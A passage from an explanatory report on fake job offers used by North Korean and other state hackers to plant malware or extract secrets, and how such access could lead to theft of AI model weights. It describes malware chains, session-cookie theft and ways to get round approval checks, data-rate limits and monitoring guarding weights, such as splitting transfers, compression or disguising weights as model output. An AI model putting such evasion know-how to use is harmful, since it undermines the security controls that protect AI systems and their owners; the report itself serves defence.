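A year later, after a China specialist asked publicly about a Singapore firm that was approaching security analysts, FDD researchers found four similar websites, all registered in 2026. One gave the registration number of an unrelated London charity, phone numbers that regulators reserve for film and television, and "recent" publications dated months in the future. The researchers were more cautious than before, acknowledging in *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) that their evidence "does not concretely tie the websites to Chinese intelligence". Whoever runs the websites, a false charity number is reason enough for a job candidate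 to stop replying.

### If the target were an AI engineer

Most of these people knew about government policy or military matters, but The Japan Times (2025) quoted an FDD researcher as saying that the Smiao network also sought AI researchers. A recruiter could use the same five steps on an AI engineer, but the trial report would be more dangerous.

Government secrets usually carry a label. Mallory's documents did, and he told Yang that he had blacked out the words "TOP SECRET" on one so that nobody would notice it. An official who writes a trial report from newspapers can also be fairly sure that she has left out classified material. An engineer has more trouble telling what is secret, because her know-how has no label and she may have learned a company secret and a published method in the same week from the same colleague. She could reveal a valuable technique even in a two-page report.

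A rival who learned a few unpublished techniques could save a lot of money and time. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

Suppose that the recruiter in the invented case asks the engineer for several short reports. He might arrange his requests like this:

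| What the client asks for | Why it seems harmless | What the answer could give away |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of open-source programs for serving large models | Anyone can download them | Little, except how much she knows |
| Two pages on how leading companies clean their training data | Researchers publish papers about it | A step that her employer has kept secret |
| A list of published training methods that fail on very large models | She only says what doesn't work | The results of costly experiments, which a rival can now skip |
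| A "typical" layout for a group of serving machines | She leaves out her employer's name | Her employer's layout, because it is the one she knows best |
| The job titles of people who approve access to such machines | Many of them list their titles online | Whom to approach next |

The second request looks like an ordinary trial report, but that report could already give away the secrets the recruiter wants. The recruiter may never need to press her for anything more privileged, so she may never reach the moment that alarmed the former State Department official. She might remember the work as an easy $800 if the client disappears after paying for two reports.

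The same method works badly for model weights, because stealing them requires someone to act on a computer system. Reports such as the last two in the table would help to prepare the theft. But a client who asked a consultant to copy her employer's model could hardly claim to want her opinion, and even an engineer who had suspected nothing until then would almost certainly understand what was going on. A recruiter who wants the weights therefore needs someone who is willing to steal them, as Mallory was willing to sell documents, or has to trick the engineer into giving access without realising it.

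## How does a fake job offer put malware on an engineer's computer?

To infect a target's computer, attackers only need her to open one file or run one program, and she may never learn that she helped them. North Korean hackers run the two best-documented campaigns of this kind. In Operation Dream Job, they usually send people in defence and aerospace a document about an attractive job. In Contagious Interview, they give software developers a coding project that contains malware.

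### Operation Dream Job from 2019 to 2026

The Slovak security company ESET published the first report on the campaign in June 2020. *Aerospace and military companies in the crosshairs of cyberspies* (2020) describes attacks in Europe and the Middle East between September and December 2019, which ESET called Operation In(ter)ception after one of the malware files. In July the American company McAfee described similar attacks as Operation North Star. In August the Israeli security company ClearSky published *Operation ‘Dream Job’* (2020). MITRE's *Operation Dream Job* (2023) notes that by 2022 researchers were using ClearSky's name for all three operations.

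The fake recruiters that ClearSky investigated claimed to represent Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE. ClearSky estimated that the hackers had infected several dozen companies and organisations in Israel and elsewhere since the start of 2020. Israel's defence ministry said it had stopped an attack on the country's defence manufacturers, but ClearSky insisted that the hackers had succeeded, according to Vumetric's *UK Cybersecurity Firm Says North Korean Attacks on Israel Successful* (2020). The two may have been referring to different victims, since ClearSky's estimate included companies outside Israel.

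The job offers have changed little since then, but the files have changed more. In 2020 the hackers hid malware in Word documents or sent a job description with a PDF reader they had altered. Later they also altered remote-access programs, which let someone control one computer from another. In *Lazarus group evolves its infection chain with old and new malware*, the security company Kaspersky explains that the hackers told targets to use these programs to connect to a server for a skills test. In 2025 they targeted European drone developers, according to OffSeq's *North Korean Hackers Lure Defense Engineers With Fake Jobs*. SecuriTricks' *From Dream Job to Malware* (October 2025) found malware meant to steal system administrators' credentials.

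Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, exposed the latest wave in August 2026. The hackers were again offering jobs at Lockheed Martin. *North Korean Lazarus Group Uses Windows Zero-Day in Operation Dream Job* (Paganini, 2026) lists confirmed targets in France, Germany, Brazil and India. Some victims received a genuine PDF viewer packaged with a malicious library, a file of extra code that the viewer loads when it starts. The library displayed the job description while it quietly loaded more malware.

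Other victims downloaded a viewer called SecurityPDF from websites that imitated Enveil, a privacy technology company with no connection to the attack. The viewer launched its malware only when it opened a PDF containing a hidden marker, so a cautious person who tried it on an ordinary document would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Searching for the company might not have helped either, because the fake sites appeared at the top of search results, according to TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google*.

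The hackers also had a zero-day in Windows, a flaw that Microsoft didn't yet know about. It gave them full control of an infected computer and helped them hide from security software. Microsoft fixed it on 11 August, two weeks after Check Point reported it. The flaw was useful only to someone who was already running code on the computer, so the hackers still had to convince a person that the job was real.

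### One intrusion, from the first message to the theft

ESET reconstructed the 2019 attacks with two of the affected European companies, so its account may combine what happened to several employees. The hackers first created LinkedIn profiles for supposed human resources staff at Collins Aerospace and General Dynamics, two large American companies in the targets' field. They then found employees of the companies they wanted to break into and wrote to them about a job. In ESET's *Operation In(ter)ception* (2020), a researcher calls the message "a quite believable job offer".

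When a target showed interest, the hackers either sent a file through LinkedIn or moved the conversation to email. Their email addresses matched the invented recruiters' names, and the emails linked to a file on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. In the later attacks that ClearSky investigated, the hackers moved to WhatsApp or the target's personal email instead.

The file was a password-protected compressed archive. According to ClearSky's summary of the case, the hackers took a target's request for the password as confirmation that the target was trying to open the archive, and then deleted the fake profile.

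The archive contained a Windows shortcut. When the target clicked it, a PDF that seemed to list salaries for the advertised jobs opened in the web browser. In the background, the shortcut created a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at set times. The task regularly fetched instructions from the hackers' server, so the hackers still had access after the target closed the PDF.

The hackers used this access to install a backdoor, a program that carries out commands from a remote server. To avoid attention, they named files and folders after familiar companies such as Intel and Nvidia. They also signed some of their malware with a digital certificate in the name of a real company in Pennsylvania, which made it look like legitimate software.

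The attackers then tried to move from the first computer into the rest of the company's network. In Packet Storm's *North Korea's state hackers caught engaging in BEC scams*, ESET's Jean-Ian Boutin explained that they requested a list of employees and administrators from the company's directory server, which keeps a central record of user accounts. They then tried many possible passwords on the administrators' accounts. An administrator's password would have given them access to far more of the network than the first victim had.

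Finally, the attackers uploaded data to Dropbox using their own version of a publicly available program. ESET couldn't tell which files they wanted, but the job titles of the people they contacted suggested an interest in technical and business information.

In one case the hackers also tried to steal money. They found a pending invoice in the victim's email and wrote to the customer from an email address that resembled the victim's, asking for payment into the hackers' bank account. The customer questioned the amount. When the hackers pressed for payment, the customer wrote to the victim's real address, which alerted the victim.

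### What a conversation achieves that an email doesn't

The hackers behind Dream Job talked to targets for days or weeks, which gave them advantages over ordinary phishers. An ordinary phishing email has to get past a company's mail filter and persuade the reader in a single message.

Targets have a reason to keep a job offer quiet, since few employees want their colleagues to know they are thinking of leaving. ClearSky points out that this secrecy also gives the recruiter an excuse to use the target's personal email, which the company's filters don't check.

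The hackers wanted the target to open the file at work, because they might learn nothing about the company if the target opened it on a phone or a home network. ClearSky found that they studied the target's daily routine and chose when to send the file, which someone sending thousands of identical emails can't do for each recipient.

When a target had technical trouble with the malicious file, the hackers phoned to help fix it. JPCERT/CC warns people to be suspicious of a LinkedIn contact who keeps asking whether they have run a file and what kind of computer they have.

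Conversation also works on people who aren't looking for a new job. The hackers urged reluctant targets to read the full details before deciding, which sounds reasonable and requires no commitment. Opening the document is enough for the hackers, even if the target then turns down the job.

This takes a lot of work. ClearSky estimated that the North Korean group Lazarus employed dozens of researchers and intelligence staff on the campaign. A strange accent or the wrong slang on a phone call could expose the operation, and a target who became suspicious at the last moment could waste weeks of work. That much effort makes more sense for stealing a defence company's secrets than for stealing a random person's passwords.

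### A coding test that contains malware

The hackers behind Contagious Interview send malware in the files for a job test. They pose as employers and ask a developer to review, repair or run a software project. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, ESET calls the campaign DeceptiveDevelopment and found that it targeted freelancers on blockchain and cryptocurrency projects.

Running unfamiliar code is a normal part of a technical interview. An employer wants to know how a candidate handles a project that someone else wrote, so the candidate downloads it and installs its dependencies, the other packages it needs. A project can have hundreds of dependencies, and few candidates would read them all first. Some installation programs also automatically run commands that the project's author included, so the candidate can start the malware before reading any of the code.

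A developer who refuses to run a stranger's program during a hiring process may seem to be avoiding a test, whereas an accountant would have good reason to refuse. Slashdot's *North Korean Hackers Posed as Recruiters. They Infected 30,000 Devices Worldwide* (2026) quotes one fake recruiter who wrote, "I would like to verify your technical abilities", and asked the target to download a file and complete a task, as an honest employer might.

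The hackers can also design the test so that the engineer has to run the code, not just read it. Bitdefender's *Lazarus Group Targets Organizations with Sophisticated LinkedIn Recruiting Scam* describes a fake recruiter who unknowingly approached one of the security company's own researchers. The recruiter offered part-time, remote work on a cryptocurrency exchange. After asking for a CV or a link to the researcher's own code, the recruiter sent a demo of the project and a list of questions that the researcher could answer only by running it.

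A disguised section of the code downloaded malware from another server. The malware worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, all of which developers use. It took cryptocurrency wallet data and saved browser passwords, then downloaded other programs that recorded keystrokes and searched for documents and private keys. These programs also collected environment variables, which are settings where developers often store passwords for other systems. The hackers could also use the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

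Much of this would be just as useful to someone who wanted access to an AI company's systems. If a developer takes the test on a work laptop, a thief who only wanted her savings could end up with her employer's credentials.

The hackers also reach developers through their ordinary tools. In January 2026 they were abusing Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, according to FIR Risk's *E78* (2026). CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, later noted reports that they had placed malicious packages in five public code collections. Developers routinely download dependencies from such collections, so a package could infect someone who had never spoken to a recruiter.

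### The project Imankulov didn't install

Imankulov received one of these projects in June 2026 from the recruiter who was using an arts journalist's identity. The recruiter said a small cryptocurrency start-up had a broken prototype and needed a lead engineer. After a couple of days of messages, she sent him a public code repository (an online folder containing a project and its history) and asked him to look at a problem with some outdated packages.

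The request suited the attack because the obvious way to investigate a problem with packages is to install them, and in this project installation alone was enough to start the malware. The project's settings made the installer launch the main program, which loaded a file that looked like a set of software tests. One long line among the disabled tests in that file contacted a server and ran whatever code the server sent back.

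This arrangement let the hackers keep most of their malware out of the repository, change it at any time, and send different code to different victims. They split the server's address into pieces that the program joined when it ran, to make the address harder to find by searching.

Imankulov felt something was wrong, so he rented a temporary server and downloaded the project there instead of onto his own computer. He then asked an AI agent to look for anything suspicious. The agent could read and search the files but not run them, and it found the backdoor almost immediately. Imankulov thought using the agent had worked better than reading the code himself, because the malicious part looked like a beginner's untidy work.

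He told the recruiter that he couldn't install the project, but she kept pushing him to do it. He stopped his investigation before letting the server send its code, so he couldn't say what the malware would have stolen or who was behind it. He reported the repository to GitHub, which hosted it, and the recruiter to LinkedIn. The code was still online when he published his account.

Imankulov wrote that he could easily have installed the project on a day when he was tired or rushed. Hackers also target people with strong technical backgrounds. Kärmas (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers are targeting Estonia's IT experts, report finds* that North Koreans had recently targeted one of Estonia's best-known computer experts.

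### Freelancers who conducted the interviews

Imankulov exchanged only written messages with his recruiter. In the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, exposed a scheme in which candidates met interviewers on video. One of its journalists had applied for a software engineering job at a supposed blockchain company. The company interviewed him even though he had no engineering experience and stated on his LinkedIn profile that he investigated digital deception.

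In one fake interview, two men met a candidate on a video call. One, who called himself Anthony Lander and said he was in Miami, said the candidate would do a live coding exercise so that the interviewers could see how he approached problems. The exercise contained a hidden backdoor that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets once a candidate began working with the code. Candidates in a live interview have little chance to inspect a project first, and may not want to keep the interviewers waiting to do so.

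Some of the interviewers didn't know they were working for hackers. The organisers had hired freelancers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Colombia and Bangladesh, paid them in cryptocurrency, and given them scripts and coaching on how to seem more professional. The freelancers interviewed candidates, kept track of applications and answered questions from people who had become suspicious. They had their own workspace on Slack, an office messaging service. Their boss used several names and never showed his face or spoke to them by phone.

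Indicator's reporter interviewed six workers and obtained internal messages, documents and payment addresses. One worker, who also had a government job in Bangladesh, was apparently responsible for obtaining LinkedIn profiles for the operation. The company kept changing its name, from Genusix Labs to Keras Labs, and at one point the organisers impersonated Kuru Labs, a real cryptocurrency company.

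Unwitting interviewers solve some of the problems that ClearSky noticed in 2020. A freelancer can appear on camera, speak naturally and sincerely assure a nervous candidate that the company is real. A video call is therefore much weaker proof that a recruiter is honest, because a candidate who watches for signs of lying may find none in an interviewer who believes the story.

It is less clear that the extra effort infects more computers. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at Expel who examined Indicator's material, said he wouldn't have expected a whole interview process to increase the infection rate. The effort the hackers put in suggests that they disagree, but Indicator's findings don't include how many candidates ran the code.

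### How the two campaigns differ

| | Operation Dream Job | Contagious Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Espionage, with occasional attempts to steal money | Cryptocurrency and passwords |
| Usual targets | Employees of defence and aerospace companies | Software developers, especially in cryptocurrency |
| Lure | A post at a well-known company | A coding test or a project that needs fixing |
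| What the target opens | A job description, often with an altered PDF viewer | A software project |
| Best place for it to run | A work computer | Any computer with wallets or saved passwords |
| What the malware does | Gives lasting access to the employer's network | Quickly steals passwords and wallets, and often leaves a backdoor |

These different aims explain many of the other differences between the attacks. A spy who wants a missile company's designs has to reach particular employees and stay in the network long enough to find the right files, while a thief who wants cryptocurrency can approach thousands of developers and take whatever each one has.

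The figures for Contagious Interview fit the second description. In September 2026, security agencies from the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia said the hackers had infected more than 30,000 devices in over 100 countries. The hackers had also taken nearly $11 million from more than 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets, according to *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026). That averages roughly $1,500 per wallet, although some victims probably lost far more than others. The total doesn't include the value of stolen passwords, which the hackers can use in other attacks.

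The agencies also said that the hackers often impersonate AI companies. This doesn't show whether the hackers want AI secrets, because AI companies are attractive employers for many kinds of developer.

The campaigns have always shared some methods, and the hackers behind Dream Job have also used skills tests. A developer who falls for a fake interview may be using a work computer, and Bitdefender warned that running code from such an interview on a company's device could expose the employer's data. After infecting a work computer, the hackers can decide whether to take the victim's money, explore the employer's network or do both.

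### Who is behind them, and what the names mean

Researchers generally attribute Dream Job to Lazarus, though their confidence has varied. In 2020 ESET found only hints of a link, such as similar targets and a sample that carried known Lazarus malware. ClearSky also found overlaps in the source code and attributed the campaign to North Korea "with high probability". That August, two US agencies, including the FBI, released details of BLINDINGCAN, malware that North Korean hackers had apparently used in Dream Job, according to Vumetric's *U.S. Details North Korean Malware Used in Attacks on Defense Organizations* (2020).

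Check Point had more to compare in 2026 because the hackers were using ForestTiger, a backdoor known from earlier Lazarus attacks, and a new version of another Lazarus tool. Reused malware is good evidence that the same group is responsible, as long as other hackers don't have copies. The similar job offers and targets make a coincidence even less likely.

The government agencies that issued the September 2026 warning call the group behind Contagious Interview WaterPlum. They place it under the 313 General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which answers to the Central Committee of North Korea's ruling party. They also found that WaterPlum's members had used the same internet addresses as North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs abroad under false names. Some people belong to both groups, so a fake recruiter may also be applying for real jobs.

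Separate evidence links Indicator's fake company to North Korea. Google's threat analysts found overlaps with UNC5975, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, and the analysis company TRM Labs examined two of the organisers' wallets. Hutchins called the operation "almost certainly North Korean", but allowed for a small chance of error.

Security companies often give the same hackers different names because each company sees different victims, malware and servers. Eventus Security's *WaterPlum APT Targets Crypto Job Seekers Through ClickFake Interviews with OtterCandy Malware* treats Famous Chollima, Storm-1877, Void Dokkaebi and Wagemole as names for the Contagious Interview group. But GBHackers' *North Korean Hackers Posed as Job Recruiters and Seekers* (2024) uses Wagemole for a separate operation in which North Koreans apply for jobs.

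The name "Lazarus" is especially broad. Hive Pro's *Operation Dream Job* lists Diamond Sleet, Citrine Sleet, Jade Sleet and TraderTraitor among the group's other names, although some companies use these names for separate groups. Bitdefender attributed the fake project its researcher received to Lazarus, even though the method matches Contagious Interview, a campaign JPCERT/CC also associates with Lazarus. A victim therefore can't tell from the name whether the hackers wanted secrets or money, and the malware and the stolen files are better clues.

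New names also keep appearing. *North Korean phishing scheme targets hundreds of workers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Proofpoint described UNK_DeadDrop, another North Korean group that lures developers with fake jobs. A new name may refer to new people or to people another company has watched for years.

### Iranian hackers and the coding test

Iranian groups use the same lure. In 2020 ClearSky, citing research from 2017, noted that the group APT33 had impersonated recruiters. More recently, the group Nimbus Manticore has sent fake job offers to European defence, telecommunications and aerospace companies, according to Hackread's *Iranian Hackers Use Fake Job Lures to Breach Europe’s Critical Industries*. In September 2026 Kaspersky reported that Mirage Kitten, an Iran-linked espionage group, was using coding tests against software engineers in aviation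 and financial technology, mainly in Egypt, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. According to Gibson (2026) in *LinkedIn recruitment phishing, cross-platform spyware target MEA*, the fake recruiters gave candidates one to three hours and told them not to use AI coding assistants. These rules, which many honest employers also set, discouraged candidates from checking the code with a tool that would probably have found the malware, as Imankulov's agent did.

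Mirage Kitten used the same lure as Contagious Interview, but its aim was closer to Dream Job's. Some of its malware hid in the developer's code editor or altered her local copies of projects so that it started again whenever she saved or merged her work. Kaspersky's Omar Amin said developers are very valuable targets for espionage because they typically have elevated access to their employers' networks.

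## How could one engineer's access lead to stolen model weights?

Malware on an engineer's laptop doesn't usually give an attacker immediate access to the weights, because they shouldn't be stored there. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by how capable an attacker each should stop, and from SL2 upwards it recommends storing weights only on servers. An attacker who has fooled the engineer in the invented case therefore still has to get from her laptop to the serving machines, read the weights, and send a very large file out of the company.

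### From the laptop to the weights

The most useful things on the laptop may be the engineer's open sessions. When she logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a session cookie, a piece of data showing that she has already entered her password and passed any second check. An attacker who copies the cookie can often use the site as her until the session expires, without her phone or security key. The laptop may also hold keys for connecting to servers and tokens that let programs log in automatically.

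These credentials may not give access to the weights, but they probably let the attacker read some of the company's internal code. The code can reveal where the company keeps its models and which programs load them, and developers sometimes leave passwords in it by mistake. An attacker who can also change the code may be able to use the build system, which automatically turns code into finished software. Build systems have their own credentials, so a malicious change can end up running on machines the engineer can't log in to.

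A company can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve changes and other sensitive actions. The attacker must then fool a colleague as well, or make a request that looks harmless. RAND's measures for SL3 include such approval for access to the weights. But the rule only helps if the approval comes from someone else. In October 2026, hackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting software to AI models. They used stolen login tokens both to submit the releases and to approve them, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

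An attacker who reaches the right servers may still be unable to open the weight files. At SL3, RAND recommends that authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. An attacker who impersonates the engineer would then have only her limited access, and would need a flaw in that software or a less protected copy of the weights to steal them.

The company can limit how fast data leaves the servers and investigate unusual transfers. For Security Level 4 (SL4), RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware so that an attacker who takes over the software can't remove it.

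These recommendations, which RAND published in 2024, don't describe what any particular company does. A company that has skipped several of them leaves an attacker a much shorter path to the weights. For example, RAND's benchmark for SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. An outsider using the engineer's logged-in sessions benefits from the same gap, because most of the company's systems can't distinguish him from the engineer.

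### A work laptop, a personal laptop and a willing engineer

How much of this path remains depends on where the attacker starts.

| | Her work laptop | Her personal laptop | The engineer cooperates knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can use | Work sessions, server keys, local copies of code | Personal accounts, plus any work credentials she has saved there | Everything she has permission to do |
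| Second login check | A stolen session may avoid it | A new login will probably fail without her | She passes it herself |
| Approval by a colleague | The attacker has to write a believable request | The same, after first getting into a work account | She can ask someone who trusts her |
| What might expose the theft | Security software on the laptop, odd activity from her account | A login from an unfamiliar device | A colleague's suspicion, or a change of heart |

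The work laptop is the most direct way in, but the company can monitor it. A personal laptop usually has no company security software, so malware may survive there for months. It may also hold work credentials, because browsers often sync saved passwords between a person's devices, and an engineer who once checked her work messages at home may still be logged in.

If an engineer is willing to help, most identity checks will no longer prevent the theft. She also knows which requests will look normal. She may still be unable to read the weight files, and a limit on outgoing data slows her transfers as much as anyone else's. But if she can enter the data centre, she may be able to carry the weights out instead of sending them over the network, since a drive smaller than a phone can hold a terabyte. RAND's SL3 measures therefore include routine searches for unauthorised devices, and its SL4 measures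 would ban devices near the machines that store the weights.

### The Ronin theft

Cryptocurrency thefts are the best-documented cases in which attackers used a fake job to reach an organisation's most valuable asset. In one of the largest, in March 2022, hackers stole from Ronin, a blockchain network that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. They took the money from Ronin's bridge, which holds cryptocurrency while people use it on another network.

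The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto* describes, based on two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the case, how fake recruiters targeted employees of Sky Mavis. The recruiters claimed to represent a company that didn't exist and encouraged employees to apply for jobs, through LinkedIn according to one source. A senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews and got an offer with extremely generous pay. The offer was a PDF that installed spyware when the engineer downloaded it. In its post-mortem, *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis confirmed that an attack on social channels had compromised one employee, but it didn't mention a job.

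The hackers used the engineer's access to get into Sky Mavis' systems and then into its validators, the computers that approve transactions. A withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from five of Ronin's nine validators. Sky Mavis controlled four, so compromising that company alone should not have been enough.

The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, an organisation that supports the game. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO let it sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Once the hackers were inside Sky Mavis, they used that permission to get the signature.

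The attackers withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, in two transactions. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and didn't notice for six days. The Block valued the loss at $540 million, while Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* put it at $625 million. The outlets probably used prices from different days, since their totals work out to about $2,960 and $3,450 per ether. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus.

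Ronin required approval from five of its nine validators, but the approvals weren't independent because anyone who controlled Sky Mavis effectively had five votes. An AI company could make the same mistake if one administrator can use several accounts to approve a request, or if an engineer who changes teams keeps her old permissions. Sky Mavis responded by adding validators, requiring human involvement in very large withdrawals and giving employees work-only devices.

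### The DMM Bitcoin theft

In May 2024, the Japanese cryptocurrency exchange DMM Bitcoin lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, worth $308 million at the time. The hackers got in through Ginco, which makes cryptocurrency wallet software. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack as Losses Surge* (2024) reports the FBI's statement that a North Korean hacker posing as a recruiter contacted a Ginco employee on LinkedIn that March. The employee had access to Ginco's wallet management systems.

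The recruiter sent the employee a link to a malicious Python script on GitHub, presented as a pre-employment test. The employee copied the script to a personal GitHub page, and the hackers then compromised the employee. About two months later, they used stolen session cookies to impersonate the employee and enter Ginco's unencrypted communication system. Investigators believe that in late May the hackers altered a genuine transaction request from someone at DMM so that the bitcoin went to them.

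The login check failed because the system accepted whoever held the stolen session as the employee. The payment request also had too little protection, since an intruder in the communication system could change it. A real employee had already requested a payment, so the hackers didn't have to invent one and persuade DMM to make it. A second person's approval gives little protection if an attacker can change the request afterwards or change what that person sees.

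*Alert*, from Japan's Financial Services Agency, puts the loss at about 48.2 billion yen and describes the hackers, known as TraderTraitor, as part of Lazarus. DMM Bitcoin shut down that December, according to The Hacker News (2024). The investigating agencies also said that TraderTraitor often approaches several employees of one company at once, as the fake recruiters did at Sky Mavis. Small chances add up, as in Nevo's calculation about leaks. If ten employees each have an independent 5% chance of running the file, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

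AI companies also have suppliers in Ginco's position, including cloud providers and contractors who maintain their systems. These suppliers' employees may not appear on the AI company's list of people with access to the weights.

### Why weights are harder to take than cryptocurrency

Both thefts show that a fake job can get attackers through several layers of protection. But the last step is very different for weights because of their size. A private key, the secret number that authorises a cryptocurrency payment, is usually 32 bytes long. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, about 31 billion times as much data.

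The time to send a file is its size divided by the connection speed. At 10 kilobytes per second, five private keys take about a sixtieth of a second, while the model takes more than three years. The table also includes a version of the model compressed to half its size.

| Speed of transfer | Full model (1 terabyte) | Compressed model (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
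| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 125 megabytes per second (a 1-gigabit connection) | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |

Part of a stolen document is still readable, but a model with half its weights missing is unlikely to work. A slow theft also gives the company time to notice, and a model that took three years to steal would be badly out of date. RAND likewise considered the size of leading models an advantage for defenders because it makes theft easier to monitor and prevent.

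Data centres have links far faster than one gigabit per second, so a transfer takes days or years only if the company limits the transfer rate or the attacker deliberately goes slowly to avoid attention. The limit also has to cover all the machines together, because an attacker who sends 10 kilobytes per second from each of 100 machines gets a total of one megabyte per second.

Compression also helps the thief. Engineers routinely store weights with fewer bits each so that a model costs less to run, usually with some loss of quality, and a thief may accept a slightly worse model. The thief could also look for another copy in a backup, on a research cluster or in a partner's data centre. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to bypass a security system altogether. If such a copy is on a machine with an unrestricted connection, the limit on the main servers makes no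 difference.

Strict limits on outgoing data are especially difficult to set on machines that serve the public. Suppose a popular model produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes of text per token. The company can't cap that traffic at 10 kilobytes per second, because the answers alone take up 4 megabytes per second. An attacker who could disguise the weights as answers might use a quarter of that capacity and copy out a terabyte in 11.6 days. The company would have to check the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume.

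Stealing weights is also harder to notice than stealing cryptocurrency, because copying them leaves the original in place. When cryptocurrency is stolen, the balance falls, and the owner will eventually notice. Even so, Sky Mavis took six days to discover that hundreds of millions of dollars were missing. In six days, an attacker sending 1 megabyte per second would have about 518 gigabytes, more than the whole compressed model.

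### A fake business contact that reached OpenAI

An attacker can get malware into an AI company without fooling anyone who works there. The company's engineers build on thousands of free software packages that other people maintain, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can send malware to everyone who installs the package's next version.

This happened in March 2026 to axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web. About two weeks before the malicious release, someone posing as the founder of a well-known company contacted the package's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. According to parts of Saayman's post-mortem that Solar Designer (2026) shared on a security mailing list, the attackers invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. It had channels that shared LinkedIn posts, and what he presumed were fake profiles of the company's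 staff and of other open-source maintainers. The attackers then held a video meeting with him on Microsoft Teams, apparently with several people present. A message said that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it had to do with Teams, and it gave the attackers remote access to his computer.

The attackers used his credentials for npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, to publish two malicious versions of axios on 31 March. When users reported the problem, the attackers used his account to delete the reports. Another contributor alerted npm, which removed the malicious versions about three hours after the first had appeared. People normally download the affected version lines more than 180 million times a week, so many could have installed the malicious versions in that time. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely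 Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that is mainly after money.

OpenAI was one of the victims. It disclosed in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated process had downloaded and run the malicious version of Axios. The process signs OpenAI's Mac applications, including ChatGPT, and had access to the certificate that shows users an application is genuine. A thief with the certificate could have made malware look like OpenAI's own software. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate became available, but replaced it anyway.

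In 2026, an attack that used a fake business contact reached a build system at OpenAI but, as far as anyone knows, not the model weights. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. Outsiders can't easily check that finding, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers, but it also hired an outside forensics firm and admitted its mistake. Its build process accepted whatever code currently carried a certain label instead of one fixed version, and had no minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day minimum would have kept out a version that existed for only three hours.

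The attackers compromised a package that a huge number of companies use, including OpenAI, so they may not have been looking for OpenAI.

### Other compromised packages

OpenAI had a more serious incident in May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware from TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages, infected two employees' devices. The attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could access and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also contained signing certificates for several of OpenAI's products. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials to gain further access.

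This is the first half of the path to the weights, from an employee's device to internal code and then to credentials. After the axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the malicious package, but these two devices didn't have them yet. OpenAI linked the incident to a broader campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud and gave no indication that it began with a fake business contact.

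In June attackers published malicious versions of more than 140 packages from Mastra, which makes tools for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) found that they had taken over a maintainer's account and that their methods and servers matched those of Sapphire Sleet, the North Korean group it also blames for the axios attack. Corneci (2026) reports in *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope* that the account belonged to a former contributor whose access nobody had revoked. Ronin's attackers got their fifth signature through the same kind of oversight. But Mastra's attackers could have used a leaked password rather than a fake meeting, so the takeover alone doesn't show that this was a second case like axios.

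The group may also have compromised the packages debug and chalk in September 2025. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes that compromise to the group with medium confidence and reports that the attackers tricked a trusted maintainer in each case. Citing the security company Wiz, AWS adds that the debug and chalk incident affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Some of these environments very likely belonged to AI companies, but AWS doesn't name any.

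Attackers have kept approaching maintainers since the axios incident. SecurityWeek reported that UNC1069 used similar methods against several prominent maintainers of packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, including Feross Aboukhadijeh, the chief executive of Socket. In September 2026 the security team for the programming language Rust warned that attackers were inviting its maintainers to fake video calls and asking them to install fake audio software. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* that the techniques match those of North Korean hackers, although it was unclear whether the attacks were part of an earlier campaign against Rust.

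## How common are these approaches, and have AI engineers been targeted?

Nobody knows how many people are contacted by fake recruiters each year. Reports from German, French and British intelligence give totals, but they count contacts instead of successes, cover different periods, and don't single out AI engineers. The evidence about AI engineers comes from a few separate cases, none of which clearly shows a fake recruiter targeting them.

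### Official counts of approaches

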